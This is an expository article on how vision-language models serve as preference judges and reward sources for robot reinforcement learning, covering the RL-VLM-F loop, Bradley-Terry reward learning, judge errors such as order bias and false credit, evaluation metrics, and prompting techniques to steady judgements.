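# Improving Vision-Language Models as Preference Judges and Reward Sources for Robot Control

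## How a vision-language model's judgement becomes a robot's reward

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes in both images and text. Given a picture of a robot's workspace and a written description of a task, it can indicate how well the two match, and researchers use this ability to train robots through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Engineers usually write the formula for the reward by hand, but the judgements of a vision-language model that compares robot behaviours, or scores a single one, can replace that formula.

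### Opening a drawer

A recurring task in this research is pulling open a drawer with a robot arm. The task comes from Meta-World, a collection of 50 simulated manipulation tasks for a single arm, which *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) documented and re-released. At every time step, the simulator provides an observation of 39 numbers, including the positions of the gripper, the drawer and the goal. The policy, which is the part that learns, turns the observation into an action made up of three numbers for where the gripper should move and one for its fingers. The simulator then moves the arm and returns the next observation. An observation, the action taken and the next observation make up one transition. A complete attempt at the task is a rollout, which *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) caps at 500 steps.

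Each transition also earns a reward $r$. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the return, a sum in which later rewards count for a little less:

$$R = \sum_{k} \gamma^k r_k$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number just below 1, often 0.99.

The simplest reward for the drawer is 1 when it is open and 0 otherwise. This sparse reward is hard to misinterpret, but a policy that begins with random movements may go a very long time without opening the drawer, and the algorithm can't learn from a long run of zeros. So engineers write dense rewards, which give credit for partial progress, such as moving the gripper closer to the handle, grasping the handle, and starting to move the drawer. A robot learns faster from dense rewards, but they are much harder to get right.

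Meta-World's history shows how hard it can be to write reward functions by hand. As McLean and colleagues recount, the developers based the first set of rewards on one function for moving an object past a wall, which they trimmed to suit each of the other tasks. For some tasks, no amount of optimisation against the resulting function produced a policy with a high success rate. The developers then wrote 50 mostly new functions, adding constraints to each task's reward until a standard algorithm could learn from it, and reached roughly 90% success on at least 45 tasks after 20 million training steps. The choice of reward function also affects how well a method appears to work. PaCo, a method for learning several tasks at once, reached 26.2% success on a set of ten tasks under the old rewards and 73.6% under the new ones.

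All of this happened in a simulator, where the reward formula has direct access to how far the drawer has moved. A real robot doesn't have this information, so *Unlocking Generalization for Robotics via Modularity and Scale* (2025) trains on the sparse success signal instead of Meta-World's dense rewards. Real experiments have needed extra hardware to compute a reward. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) lists accelerometers to detect an opening door and thermal cameras to detect pouring.

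A formula can also reward the wrong behaviour. Lee and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged walker on a benchmark's standard reward, and it earned the top score while walking on one leg. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a simulated care robot that had to scratch a patient's itch. The policy scored well on the benchmark's own reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

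That last paper is mainly about a rival way to save the engineer's labour: having a language model write the reward formula as code. The model proposes several reward programs, a policy trains under each, and the model revises the best program based on the results. In one run on a button-pressing task, eight candidate programs produced policies with success rates from 0% to 89%, and testing each candidate took a million training steps. These programs also generally need the environment's source code and exact state, which a judge that works from pictures does not need.

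### Embedding models and generative models

Two quite different kinds of vision-language model can do the judging. An embedding model, of which CLIP is the best known, has one encoder for images and another for text. Both produce vectors in the same space, and training on a large number of captioned pictures pulls each image's vector towards the vector of its own caption. To get a reward, one encodes the current camera image $o$ and a sentence $l$ describing the goal, such as "The drawer is opened", and takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

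$$r(o) = \frac{f_{\text{text}}(l)\cdot f_{\text{image}}(o)}{\lVert f_{\text{text}}(l)\rVert\,\lVert f_{\text{image}}(o)\rVert}$$

The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The reward requires no further training and is available at every step.

In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid to reach single-sentence goals, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", using only CLIP similarity as the reward. It learned five of eight poses with a 100% success rate, as judged by one of the researchers, who counted a rollout as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of the time steps. It succeeded 64% of the time at putting its hands on its hips, but never at crossing its arms or standing on one leg. The researchers suspect that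 the physics simulation may rule out standing on one leg because the humanoid has round feet. They attribute the trouble with the arm poses to CLIP, which does not distinguish a figure with crossed arms well enough from one that is just standing.

Success on the kneeling task also depended heavily on the model and the images. Of four CLIP models, only the largest produced a reward that trained the humanoid to kneel, and the other three resulted in 0% success. An embedding model trained mostly on photographs gives a poor signal on images that look nothing like photographs. With the simulator's original colours, the success rate was only 36% even with the largest model. More realistic colours raised it to 91%, and a better camera position raised it to 100%.

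A generative model, such as Gemini or GPT-4V, takes images as input and answers in text, so we can ask it to score an image from 0 to 1 or to choose which of two images is closer to the goal. Scores seem more convenient because they are already numbers, but they can be uninformative early in training, when almost every image shows a failure. If the model gives all these images a zero, the learner gets no information about which attempts were better. A comparison can still separate a bad attempt from a slightly less bad one.

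Much of the later work also retrains the judge, commonly with the method from *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021). *LoRA* freezes the original weight matrix $W_0$, trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, and adds their product as a correction, giving $W_0 + BA$. On GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, such an adapter cut the number of trained weights by a factor of up to 10,000.

### From comparisons to a number

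The learning algorithm needs a number for each transition, but a comparison only gives a preference between two clips. The standard way to turn preferences into rewards predates vision-language judges and comes from work with human judges. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or a video game and asked which they preferred. In some domains, people found this easier than giving absolute scores. The researchers trained a neural network, the reward model, to output rewards that would explain the answers, and trained the policy on those rewards.

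The link between answers and rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. Let $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$ be two segments of behaviour, and let $\hat r$ be the reward model. Add up its rewards over each segment to get $S_0$ and $S_1$. The predicted probability that the judge prefers $\sigma^1$ is

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_0}+e^{S_1}}, \qquad S_i=\sum_t \hat r(s^i_t,a^i_t)$$

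Suppose that in $\sigma^1$ the arm pulls the drawer halfway out and the rewards add up to 2, while in $\sigma^0$ the gripper hovers by the handle and they add up to 1. Then the probability that $\sigma^1$ is preferred is $e^2/(e^2+e^1) = 7.39/10.11$, or about 0.73. Only the difference between the sums matters, so sums of 102 and 101 would give the same probability. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who is likely to win.

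Training compares these predictions with the preference labels, the record of which segment the judge chose. With $y=1$ when the label favours $\sigma^1$ and $y=0$ when it favours $\sigma^0$, the loss for one pair is

$$L = -\,y\log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) - (1-y)\log P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1)$$

In the drawer example, a label that favours the half-open drawer gives a loss of $-\ln 0.73$, about 0.31, and training slightly widens the gap between the two sums. A label that favours the hovering gripper gives a loss of about 1.31, and training narrows the gap. The size of the gradient with respect to the gap is proportional to the error in the predicted probability, which is 0.27 for the first label and 0.73 for the second. When the reward model already orders a pair correctly, a wrong label therefore narrows the gap by more than one right label widens it.

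People are slow to give feedback, and PEBBLE, a method from Lee and colleagues, was designed to ease this problem with two additions. First, before anyone answers a question, the policy explores without a task, using an artificial reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited. The first comparisons then involve varied behaviour instead of the aimless twitching of an untrained robot. Second, PEBBLE keeps the rewards of past transitions up to date. It uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an efficient algorithm that stores these transitions in a replay buffer and learns from them many times. Because the reward model changes as new labels arrive, the stored rewards become outdated and inconsistent, so PEBBLE recomputes all of them after each change. In tests on a four-legged walking task, this relabelling brought a large gain, and the early exploration added more.

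With these changes, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward on six Meta-World tasks, but it still needed many comparisons. Lee and colleagues set budgets of 25,000 to 50,000 comparisons for opening a drawer and for sweeping a block into a hole, and a script answered them using the true reward. Christiano and colleagues' contractors averaged three to five seconds per query. At that pace, the drawer task alone would take a person at least 20 hours with 25,000 comparisons and could take nearly 70 with 50,000.

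### The RL-VLM-F loop

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, gave the comparisons to a generative model instead. The user writes one short phrase describing the goal, and the rest runs without a person. For the drawer, the procedure goes like this:

1. The current policy operates the arm. Every transition goes into the replay buffer, and a picture of the scene after each step goes into a separate store of images.
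2. After every 4,000 steps, the program draws 40 pairs of images at random from that store. The two images in a pair may come from different rollouts and from different moments in them.
3. The program sends each pair to the judge with the goal "to open the drawer". The judge first describes and compares the images in free text. A second query then turns that text into a label: 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is, and −1 if the text is unsure or finds no difference. (Splitting the query in two raised success on most of the tasks where Wang and colleagues tried it both ways.)
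4. The program leaves out every pair with the label −1.
5. The reward model trains on all the labels so far with the Bradley–Terry loss. Each segment here is a single image, so the sums in the formula shrink to one output apiece.
6. As in PEBBLE, the updated reward model recomputes the rewards of all the transitions in the replay buffer.
7. SAC updates the policy on batches from the buffer, and the cycle starts again.

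The policy maximises the output of a reward model trained on the judge's answers, and never receives those answers directly. For Meta-World, the reward model is an ensemble of three small image networks with four layers each. This reduces computation, because the large model judges at most 20,000 pairs for the drawer task while the small networks score every transition. It also gives some protection against the judge's mistakes, because a single function has to fit thousands of labels at once. Scattered errors can therefore partly cancel, though errors in the same direction will not.

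Wang and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated tasks, with five random seeds for each. One was balancing a pole on a cart. Three came from Meta-World and involved opening a drawer, pushing a football into a goal, and sweeping a cube into a hole. The other three involved soft or liquid things: folding a cloth, straightening a rope, and moving a glass of water without spilling it. They used Gemini-Pro as the judge for six of the tasks. It did badly on cloth folding, so they used GPT-4V for that task, with only 500 queries because of limits on its use.

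The comparison methods had the same information, a text description and images. One trained a reward model to reproduce scores between 0 and 1 from the same generative model. Two others used image-text similarity computed by CLIP and by BLIP-2, a later vision-language model. A fourth, used only on the Meta-World tasks, compared video of the robot with the text. An oracle version used the same kind of preference learning but took the label for each comparison from a more trusted source, the simulator's true reward.

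RL-VLM-F beat direct scoring and CLIP similarity on all seven tasks. Policies trained on the two similarity rewards solved only the pole task, the easiest of the seven. On the drawer task, the reward model trained on direct scores output zero throughout a successful opening, probably because most of those scores were zero. RL-VLM-F matched or beat the oracle on six tasks and did worse on the cloth task. It achieved these results even though many of its labels were wrong, especially when the two images showed similar progress.

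On sweeping the cube, the judge's labels led to a better policy than the true reward's labels did. The true reward included a bonus for grasping the cube, which sweeping does not require, and Wang and colleagues suspect that this bonus distorted its labels. However, the judge's goal description for this task, "to minimize the distance between the green cube and the hole", already resembles a reward formula. The drawer task's four-word description makes it a better test of what the judge could infer from the picture.

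### What made the tasks easier

The experimental conditions were easier for the judge than a real workshop would be. In the Meta-World tasks, Wang and colleagues made the simulated robot transparent so that the judge's images showed the drawer without the arm in front of it. They also moved the camera to put the target object near the centre of the picture and started the gripper close to the object. Images without the robot cannot show whether the gripper is approaching the handle, so the reward cannot reflect progress until the drawer moves. Starting the gripper near the handle shortens the distance the policy has to cover without guidance.

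The other tasks were also made easier. The cloth task began with the robot already gripping the corner, the rope task began with both ends held, and the glass of water could move only along one line. In every task, the policy worked from the simulator's exact state, including the position of the drawer, and only the reward model used images. The method therefore removed the hand-written reward formula, but the policy still needed to know where everything was. The competing rewards had nearly all the same advantages, so the ranking of methods is probably fair, but the absolute success rates may depend on those advantages. Wang and colleagues point out that image-editing software could remove the arm from real camera images, but they ran no experiment on a physical robot.

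### A baseline to improve on

RL-VLM-F has since become the standard baseline for newer methods, and much of the criticism concerns its use of paired comparisons. Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, object that each comparison carries little information, that it roughly doubles the material the judge must process, and that queries ending in a tie are wasted. They went back to judging one piece of behaviour at a time, but with a few verbal grades, such as "bad", "average" and "good", instead of a decimal score. The old difficulty returned on the drawer task, where "bad" far outnumbered the other grades early on and the reward model tended to predict it for everything until Luu and colleagues made sure that each training batch contained examples of every grade. With that fix and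 a loss less sensitive to wrong labels, their method outperformed earlier rewards from vision-language models, including RL-VLM-F.

Katkuri and colleagues instead showed the judge more images at once. RL-VLM-F calls the judge twice for each pair of images, whereas their method asks for a ranking of three, four or five images in one call. A ranking of five implies ten pairwise comparisons. The method fits the reward model with an extension of Bradley–Terry that treats a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining item. In each of three Meta-World environments, at least one ranking size did about as well as the pairwise methods or better, and the best version matched the oracle in the drawer environment. The method therefore offers efficiency and flexibility more than a clear improvement in success.

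Neither change helps if the judge cannot tell the images apart. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) tested small vision-language models on the same drawer task and found their labels no more accurate than always giving the most common answer. RL-VLM-F trained on labels of that quality earned lower returns than a policy trained with only the sparse reward.

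## How the judgements fail and how the failures are measured

Two judges with the same accuracy can do very different amounts of damage, so it helps to know what kinds of errors a judge makes as well as how many. One judge might guess on difficult pairs and get the rest right, while another consistently rewards the robot for opening the wrong drawer. With enough labels, a reward model can recover from the first judge's guesses, but more labels from the second judge only reinforce its mistake.

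### Images that show nearly the same thing

The most predictable errors occur when two images show almost the same state. In the RL-VLM-F experiments, Wang and colleagues sorted pairs of images into ten bins by the true difference in progress, such as how much further open the drawer was in one image than in the other. In each bin, they counted how often the judge gave the correct label, the wrong label or no preference. As the difference grew, the judge gave the correct label more often, and the wrong label or no preference less often. The trend was clearest for balancing the pole, opening the drawer and pushing the football. On every task, correct labels outnumbered wrong ones overall.

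This weakness probably matters most early in training, when a nearly random policy rarely moves the drawer and most pairs show it shut. However, some of the errors in the lowest bins may come from how the pairs were labelled. Wang and colleagues took the correct label from each task's reward function, which may favour an image because the gripper is closer to the handle. The judge could not detect that difference because the arm had been made transparent.

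### The order of the images

Order bias is a change in the answer caused only by the order in which the options appear. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models*, shuffled the images in questions whose answers did not depend on image order. Nearly 30% of answers differed between the best and worst shuffles for most of the open models they tested, and about 25% did for GPT-4o. Part of the cause is that these models can use information from earlier images when processing later ones, but not the reverse. When the researchers removed this asymmetry, accuracy became more even across positions.

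Newer models still have the problem, but less severely. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, tested 18 models in May 2026 and found that image order affected the answers of all of them. They showed each set of images in up to six orders, and on average a model changed its answer at least once on 24% of the items. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 10%. More capable models generally changed their answers less often.

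Neither of those tests used robot images, but Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did in *EgoTSR++*. They showed models pairs of frames from successful recordings of real robots and asked which frame was closer to completing the task, once in the natural order, with the earlier frame first, and once in reverse. Qwen3.5, an open model, was right 91.79% of the time in the natural order and 15.81% in reverse, so it chose by position in at least 76% of pairs, nearly always picking the second image. InternVL-8B was more extreme, with at least 98.8% correct in the natural order and at most 2.2% in reverse when the frames were far apart. The small Qwen2.5-VL-3B instead favoured the first image.

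OpenAI's o3 showed little of this bias. Its scores in the two orders differed by at most five points at every difficulty level, although it was right only 69% of the time. Apart from Qwen3.5, the general-purpose models in this comparison date from 2025 or earlier, so the best current models may do better. The results are still relevant to robot judges, which researchers often build from small open models such as Qwen3-VL-4B. *TASTE* (2026) tested that model on pairs of graphic designs and found that position alone determined its verdict in 77.5% of cases.

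### Noise and self-contradiction

A judge that scores single images can also give different scores to frames that show almost the same thing. Suppose a drawer opens steadily over 500 steps, so true progress rises by 0.002 per step, and each score has an independent random error of about 0.05. The difference between two neighbouring scores has an error of about 0.07, which is 35 times the real change. A reward based on those differences would be almost pure noise at any single step, though most of the errors cancel when the rewards are added up over the whole rollout.

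Training a reward model on many labels smooths out some of these errors. When Wang and colleagues plotted RL-VLM-F's learned reward along an expert's rollout, it still dipped many times while true progress was rising. But on two of the three Meta-World tasks, it peaked when the task was furthest along.

A judge may also contradict itself when the form of the question changes. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had models score robot videos and answers to questions about the videos from 1 to 5, and also compare them in pairs. GPT-5-mini's scores agreed with its comparisons 68.09% of the time, and RoboReward-4B's agreed 57.26% of the time. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained RoboReward-4B on scored robot episodes but not on comparisons, which may partly explain its lower agreement.

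### Credit for the wrong thing

A false positive is a high reward or a verdict of success for behaviour that did not complete the task. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) paired trajectories with instructions they did not match and found that reward models based on vision-language models still gave them high rewards. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) measures a similar error as "false credit", the share of failed attempts whose final score reaches the median final score of completed ones. If that median is 0.8 and 12 of 60 failed attempts have a final score of at least 0.8, the false credit is 20%.

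Some false positives are especially hard to notice because the robot does the right action to the wrong object. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) reported that RoboReward often gave its maximum reward when a robot picked up the wrong thing. The paper's own judge, Robometer, was better at matching videos of different tasks to the right instructions. But *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in Robometer when a simulated robot was asked to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and sometimes opened the upper one.

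Luo and colleagues measured how well Robometer separated outcomes using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A coin toss would get 0.5. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 against all failures but only 0.539 against the failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer. The overall figure looked good because wrong-drawer attempts were only about 17% of the failures. The others mostly made little progress and were easy to reject, with an AUROC of about 0.91:

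$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.91 \approx 0.85$$

Robometer's mean scores, which estimate the probability that the robot succeeded, were similarly close, at 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures. The average over all attempts was 0.32. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. Its scores reflected whether the robot opened a drawer, but not whether it opened the one named in the instruction. In another set of rollouts, the score passed 0.6 on 89% of the wrong-drawer failures and only 73% of the real successes. Robometer's own training recipe ends an episode as a success at that level.

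### What happened along the way

RL-VLM-F shows the judge single images, so it suits tasks where one image is enough to judge progress. An image of the finished scene can leave out much of what the robot did. *Position* (2026) describes a robot that moves an object as intended but topples a bowl on the way. The final image might show the bowl on its side, but it would not reveal the accident if the robot had put the bowl upright again. It also would not show how hard the robot pressed, which was the problem with the care robot that scratched its patient's itch.

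Giving the judge a video helps only if its scores respond to setbacks. Many judges learn from successful demonstrations in which the progress label is the fraction of time elapsed. Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Event2Reward* that such a judge may detect progress where there is none. If a robot drops a cup while lifting it onto a shelf, the next frame is later but further from the goal. Liang and colleagues show a real case where a robot dropped a marker near a pen holder and RoboReward's progress score stayed high.

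The timing of a correct step can also affect its credit. *RoboValue* (2026) found that in a task of putting several objects into a pen holder, one judge, Robo-Dopamine 2.0, gave more credit for later placements, while another, Robometer, gave more for earlier ones. In a tea-set task, where the robot can do the subtasks in more than one valid order, the credit for the same subtask could vary substantially depending on when the robot did it.

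### Which errors average out

Random errors do less harm than their number suggests. Suppose a judge compares a half-open drawer with a closed one many times and gives the wrong label with probability $\varepsilon$, independently each time. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the reward model's predicted probability matches the share of labels that favour the half-open drawer, which is $1-\varepsilon$. The gap between the two rewards is then

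$$S_{\text{half-open}} - S_{\text{closed}} = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With 10% wrong labels the gap is 2.2, and with 30% it falls to 0.85, but the half-open drawer still has the higher reward. Random errors shrink the gap and require more labels, but they reverse the order only if more than half of the labels are wrong.

Systematic errors favour the same wrong answer every time. In Luo and colleagues' second drawer study, which started from a different policy, a success outscored a wrong-drawer failure in only 37.2% of pairs. If those scores supplied the labels, a reward model that distinguished only the two outcomes would learn to score success about 0.52 lower than opening the wrong drawer, since $\ln(0.372/0.628) \approx -0.52$. More labels would only make that estimate more precise.

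Order bias can add random noise or a systematic error, depending on how the program orders the images. RL-VLM-F draws both images at random, so the better one is equally likely to come first or second. A judge that always picks the second image then produces random labels, which cancel out on average. In the test by Yang and colleagues, Qwen3.5's average accuracy over both orders was 53.8%, which would leave a gap of only about 0.15. But if the program always showed the earlier frame first, the same bias would systematically reward later frames.

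Asking the same question again removes only the randomness between calls. Paruchuri and colleagues measured this randomness on medical images by sending the same images in the same order six times. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer on 3% of items, compared with 10% when the order varied. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash changed its answer on 10% of items with the order fixed and 14% when it varied. Much of Flash's inconsistency was therefore randomness between calls, whereas most of Pro's came from the order.

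### Measuring comparisons

*Label accuracy* is the share of preference labels that match the truth. Suppose a judge labels 60 of 100 pairs correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gives no preference on the other 15. Its accuracy is 60% over all pairs but 60/85, or about 71%, over the pairs it answered. The second figure describes the labels that RL-VLM-F trains on, because the program drops pairs without a preference. Accuracy also needs a baseline, because always choosing the first image scores 70% if the first image is better in 70 of 100 pairs.

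*Agreement after swapping* is the share of pairs for which the judge picks the same image in both orders. Choosing at random gives 50% agreement on average, and always picking the second image gives 0%. In a test on camera positions, *Lost in Space?* (2026) found that GPT-5 was consistent after a swap 59.7% of the time, not far above random choice. A judge that always prefers the worse image has 100% agreement, so high agreement does not show that a judge is right.

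Yang and colleagues instead report the difference in accuracy between the two orders. This can miss inconsistency when the changes in accuracy cancel out. If a judge is right only on pairs 1 to 5 out of ten in one order, and only on pairs 6 to 10 in the other, its accuracy is 50% both times and the difference is zero, even though its verdict changed on every pair.

### Measuring scores

*Mean absolute error* is the average distance between a predicted score and the true one. Lee and colleagues use it for RoboReward, whose scores run from 1 (no progress) to 5 (finished task), and as the main measure on their benchmark, RoboRewardBench. If three episodes deserve 1, 3 and 5 and the judge gives them 2, 3 and 3, the errors are 1, 0 and 2, with a mean of 1. That is only slightly better than always answering 3, which would give a mean error of 1.2 if the five true scores were equally common. Scoring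 an episode 3 gives the same error of 2 whether the robot made no progress or finished the task, although the first mistake gives too much reward and the second too little.

*Value-order correlation* measures how closely predicted progress follows time within a successful video. Liang and colleagues calculate it as the Pearson correlation between each frame's score and its position in the video:

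$$\text{VOC} = \frac{\sum_t (t-\bar t)(\hat p_t-\bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (t-\bar t)^2}\sqrt{\sum_t(\hat p_t-\bar p)^2}}$$

Here $\hat p_t$ is the score for frame $t$, and the bars mark averages. Four frames with scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8 have a correlation of 0.88. Even a perfect judge can have a correlation below 1 if the robot drops something and recovers before succeeding, because the correct score falls for a while.

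*Kendall's tau* measures whether the judge puts failed, partial and successful attempts at the same task in the right order. It counts the correctly ordered pairs of attempts, subtracts the wrongly ordered ones and divides by the total number of pairs:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{correct pairs}-\text{wrong pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Suppose a failed attempt scores 0.3, a partial one 0.6 and a success 0.5. The failure correctly scores below the other two, but the partial attempt wrongly scores above the success, so tau is (2−1)/3, or 0.33. Tied pairs count as neither correct nor wrong.

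The *success-minus-failure gap* is the average final score of successful attempts minus that of failed ones. If these are 0.8 and 0.5, the gap is 0.3. Tau depends only on the order of the scores, whereas this gap measures how far apart they are. A judge that scores every success 0.001 above every failure would rank them perfectly but give the learner very little difference in reward to learn from.

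*EPIC distance*, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, compares a learned reward function with the true one. It ignores differences that do not change which policy is best, including scale and potential-based shaping. Shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function that assigns a number to each state. To remove it, EPIC replaces each reward $R$ with

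$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The expectation is over random actions $A$ and random states $S$ and $S'$ drawn from a fixed distribution, and any shaping term cancels out. If $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation between the two functions' adjusted rewards over many transitions, the distance is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Suppose the adjusted true rewards on four transitions are 0, 1, 2 and 3. A reward model with adjusted values of 0, 2, 4 and 6 has an EPIC distance of 0, because only the scale differs. A model with adjusted values of 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8 has a correlation of 0.88 with the true rewards and a distance of about 0.25. The maximum distance is 1, which occurs when the correlation is −1. Calculating EPIC requires the true reward for each transition, so the measure is mainly useful in simulation.

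### A model that only counts time

Value-order correlation has a serious weakness, as an invented example shows. Suppose one model's scores depend only on how much of the video has passed, while another's depend on what the robot has done. Both models score five frames from each of three attempts to open the drawer, of which one fails, one partially succeeds and one succeeds.

| | Counts time | Responds to the scene |
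|---|---|---|
| Failed attempt | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 |
| Partial attempt | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 |
| Successful attempt | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 |
| Value-order correlation (success only) | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Kendall's tau | 0 | 1 |
| Success-minus-failure gap | 0 | 0.8 |

The time-counting model has the highest value-order correlation but is useless as a reward, because it gives every attempt, including failures, a final score of 1.0. Its false credit is therefore 100%.

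Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL with a LoRA adapter on a dataset of robot failures and corrections. The fine-tuned model reached a value-order correlation of 0.701, higher than the 0.652 that Robometer achieved without training on that dataset. But its Kendall's tau was only 0.067, compared with Robometer's 0.436, and its success-minus-failure gap was 0.005, compared with 0.141.

A test that includes setbacks would expose the time-counting model more directly. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* samples videos at one frame per second and checks whether the judge's score rises and falls with true progress. Because a time-counting model's score always rises, it would match every rise in progress but miss every fall.

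## Getting steadier answers from an unchanged model

Some of a judge's errors come from how the question is asked. If a model always picks the second image, asking again with the images swapped exposes the problem. If two final scenes look alike, a line showing the robot's route can help the model tell them apart. Changes like these don't change the model's weights, so they suit large commercial models that users usually cannot retrain. However, some of them require the probabilities the model assigns to its answers as well as the text.

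### Describing the images before choosing

The two-stage prompt in RL-VLM-F is the simplest of these changes. The first query asks what each image shows and whether the two differ in how well they achieve the goal. The second asks only for the label and contains those questions and the model's answers but no images, so a text-only language model could answer it.

To test whether the split mattered, Wang and colleagues also tried a single query that listed the same three questions but asked for the label straight away. They compared the two versions on opening the drawer, pushing the football, sweeping the cube and straightening the rope, and the single query did worse on three of the four tasks, probably because a model that must reply with one digit has no written comparison to base it on. The experiment measured the trained policies, though, so it doesn't show how many labels the extra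 step corrected. The second query also can't correct a bad description. If the first answer describes a shut drawer as slightly open, the label will be based on that mistake.

Written reasoning does not always help. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) asked a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, whether a video showed a completed task. Requiring written reasoning made the resulting policies worse on both tasks they tried. Showing the model a successful demonstration for comparison also made the policies worse, as did showing it every frame instead of five. The researchers suspect that a longer input or answer makes the job harder for the model. Their experiment differs from the RL-VLM-F one in several ways, including the model and the kind of question, so it is worth testing prompts with and without written reasoning on the model that will do the judging.

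### Drawing the robot's path on the picture

Two rollouts can end with the drawer equally far open even though one gripper went straight to the handle and the other wandered around the table first. *VARP* (Singh, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) shows this difference in a single picture by drawing the gripper's path on the final image. It records the gripper's position throughout the rollout and uses the camera's known position, orientation and focal length to calculate where each point appears in the image. It then joins the points with a line that starts bright yellow and gets darker over time. The judge, GPT-4o, compares two of these images using the same two-stage prompt as RL-VLM-F.

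The paper reports a 15–20% improvement in label accuracy on Meta-World tasks, meaning percentage points. On pairs with nearly identical final scenes, accuracy rose from 68% to 84%, a gain of 16 points (24% in relative terms) that halved the share of wrong labels. If the errors were independent, the Bradley–Terry gap between the better and worse rollout would grow from $\ln(0.68/0.32) = 0.75$ to $\ln(0.84/0.16) = 1.66$.

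Part of this gain may come from how the experiment defined a correct label. As in the RL-VLM-F accuracy test, it used the simulator's reward to determine which option was better. That reward can favour a rollout for gripper movements that appear in the sketch but not in the final image.

Policy success rates also rose from below 50% with ordinary image comparisons to around 80% with the full method. But the full method also regularises the reward model using the current policy's returns, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the sketches.

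A line sketched on a flat image barely shows movement towards or away from the camera, and Singh and colleagues note that occlusions and unusual viewpoints cause difficulties. A line tracing the gripper also does not show how hard the gripper pressed or what it knocked over.

### Asking in both orders

Order bias has a simple remedy, at least in theory. Suppose image A is slightly better than image B, and the model's preference for it is worth 0.5 in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of choosing A divided by the probability of choosing B. Suppose the model also favours whichever image comes first, and that this bias is worth 1. The log-odds of choosing A are then

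$$\text{A first: } 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 \qquad\qquad \text{B first: } 0.5 - 1 = -0.5$$

The model chooses A with probability 0.82 when A comes first, but only 0.38 when B does. If it always gives its more likely answer, it picks A in the first order and B in the second. The two log-odds, 1.5 and −0.5, average to 0.5, which is the original preference without the bias and corresponds to a probability of 0.62 for A. Averaging the probabilities instead would give 0.60, or log-odds of only about 0.4, so the log-odds should be averaged before converting to a probability.

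RL-VLM-F randomises the image order, which keeps this bias from favouring either image in the long run. In the example, however, random ordering would split the labels evenly between A and B, so the reward model would learn nothing about which is better. Averaging recovers the weak preference, and the reward model can train on it by using 0.62 as the label instead of 0 or 1.

This requires access to the probabilities. A program that receives only text can query the model in both orders and drop the pairs with contradictory answers, but that may mean dropping most of them. In the test by Yang and colleagues, Qwen3.5 chose by position in at least 76% of pairs, all of which would be dropped. In the worst case, the model would be right in both orders on 15.8% of all pairs and wrong in both on 8.2%. About 66% of the remaining labels would then be correct, compared with its average accuracy of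 54% over the two orders.

Zhang (2026) tested averaging on seven open models in *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions*. For a question with $K$ possible answers, the program rotated the list of answers one place at a time, read the model's probabilities for all $K$ versions, and averaged their logarithms. The models chose from written answers in general image tasks, such as pets, satellite photographs and science questions. None of the tests involved robots or comparisons between two images.

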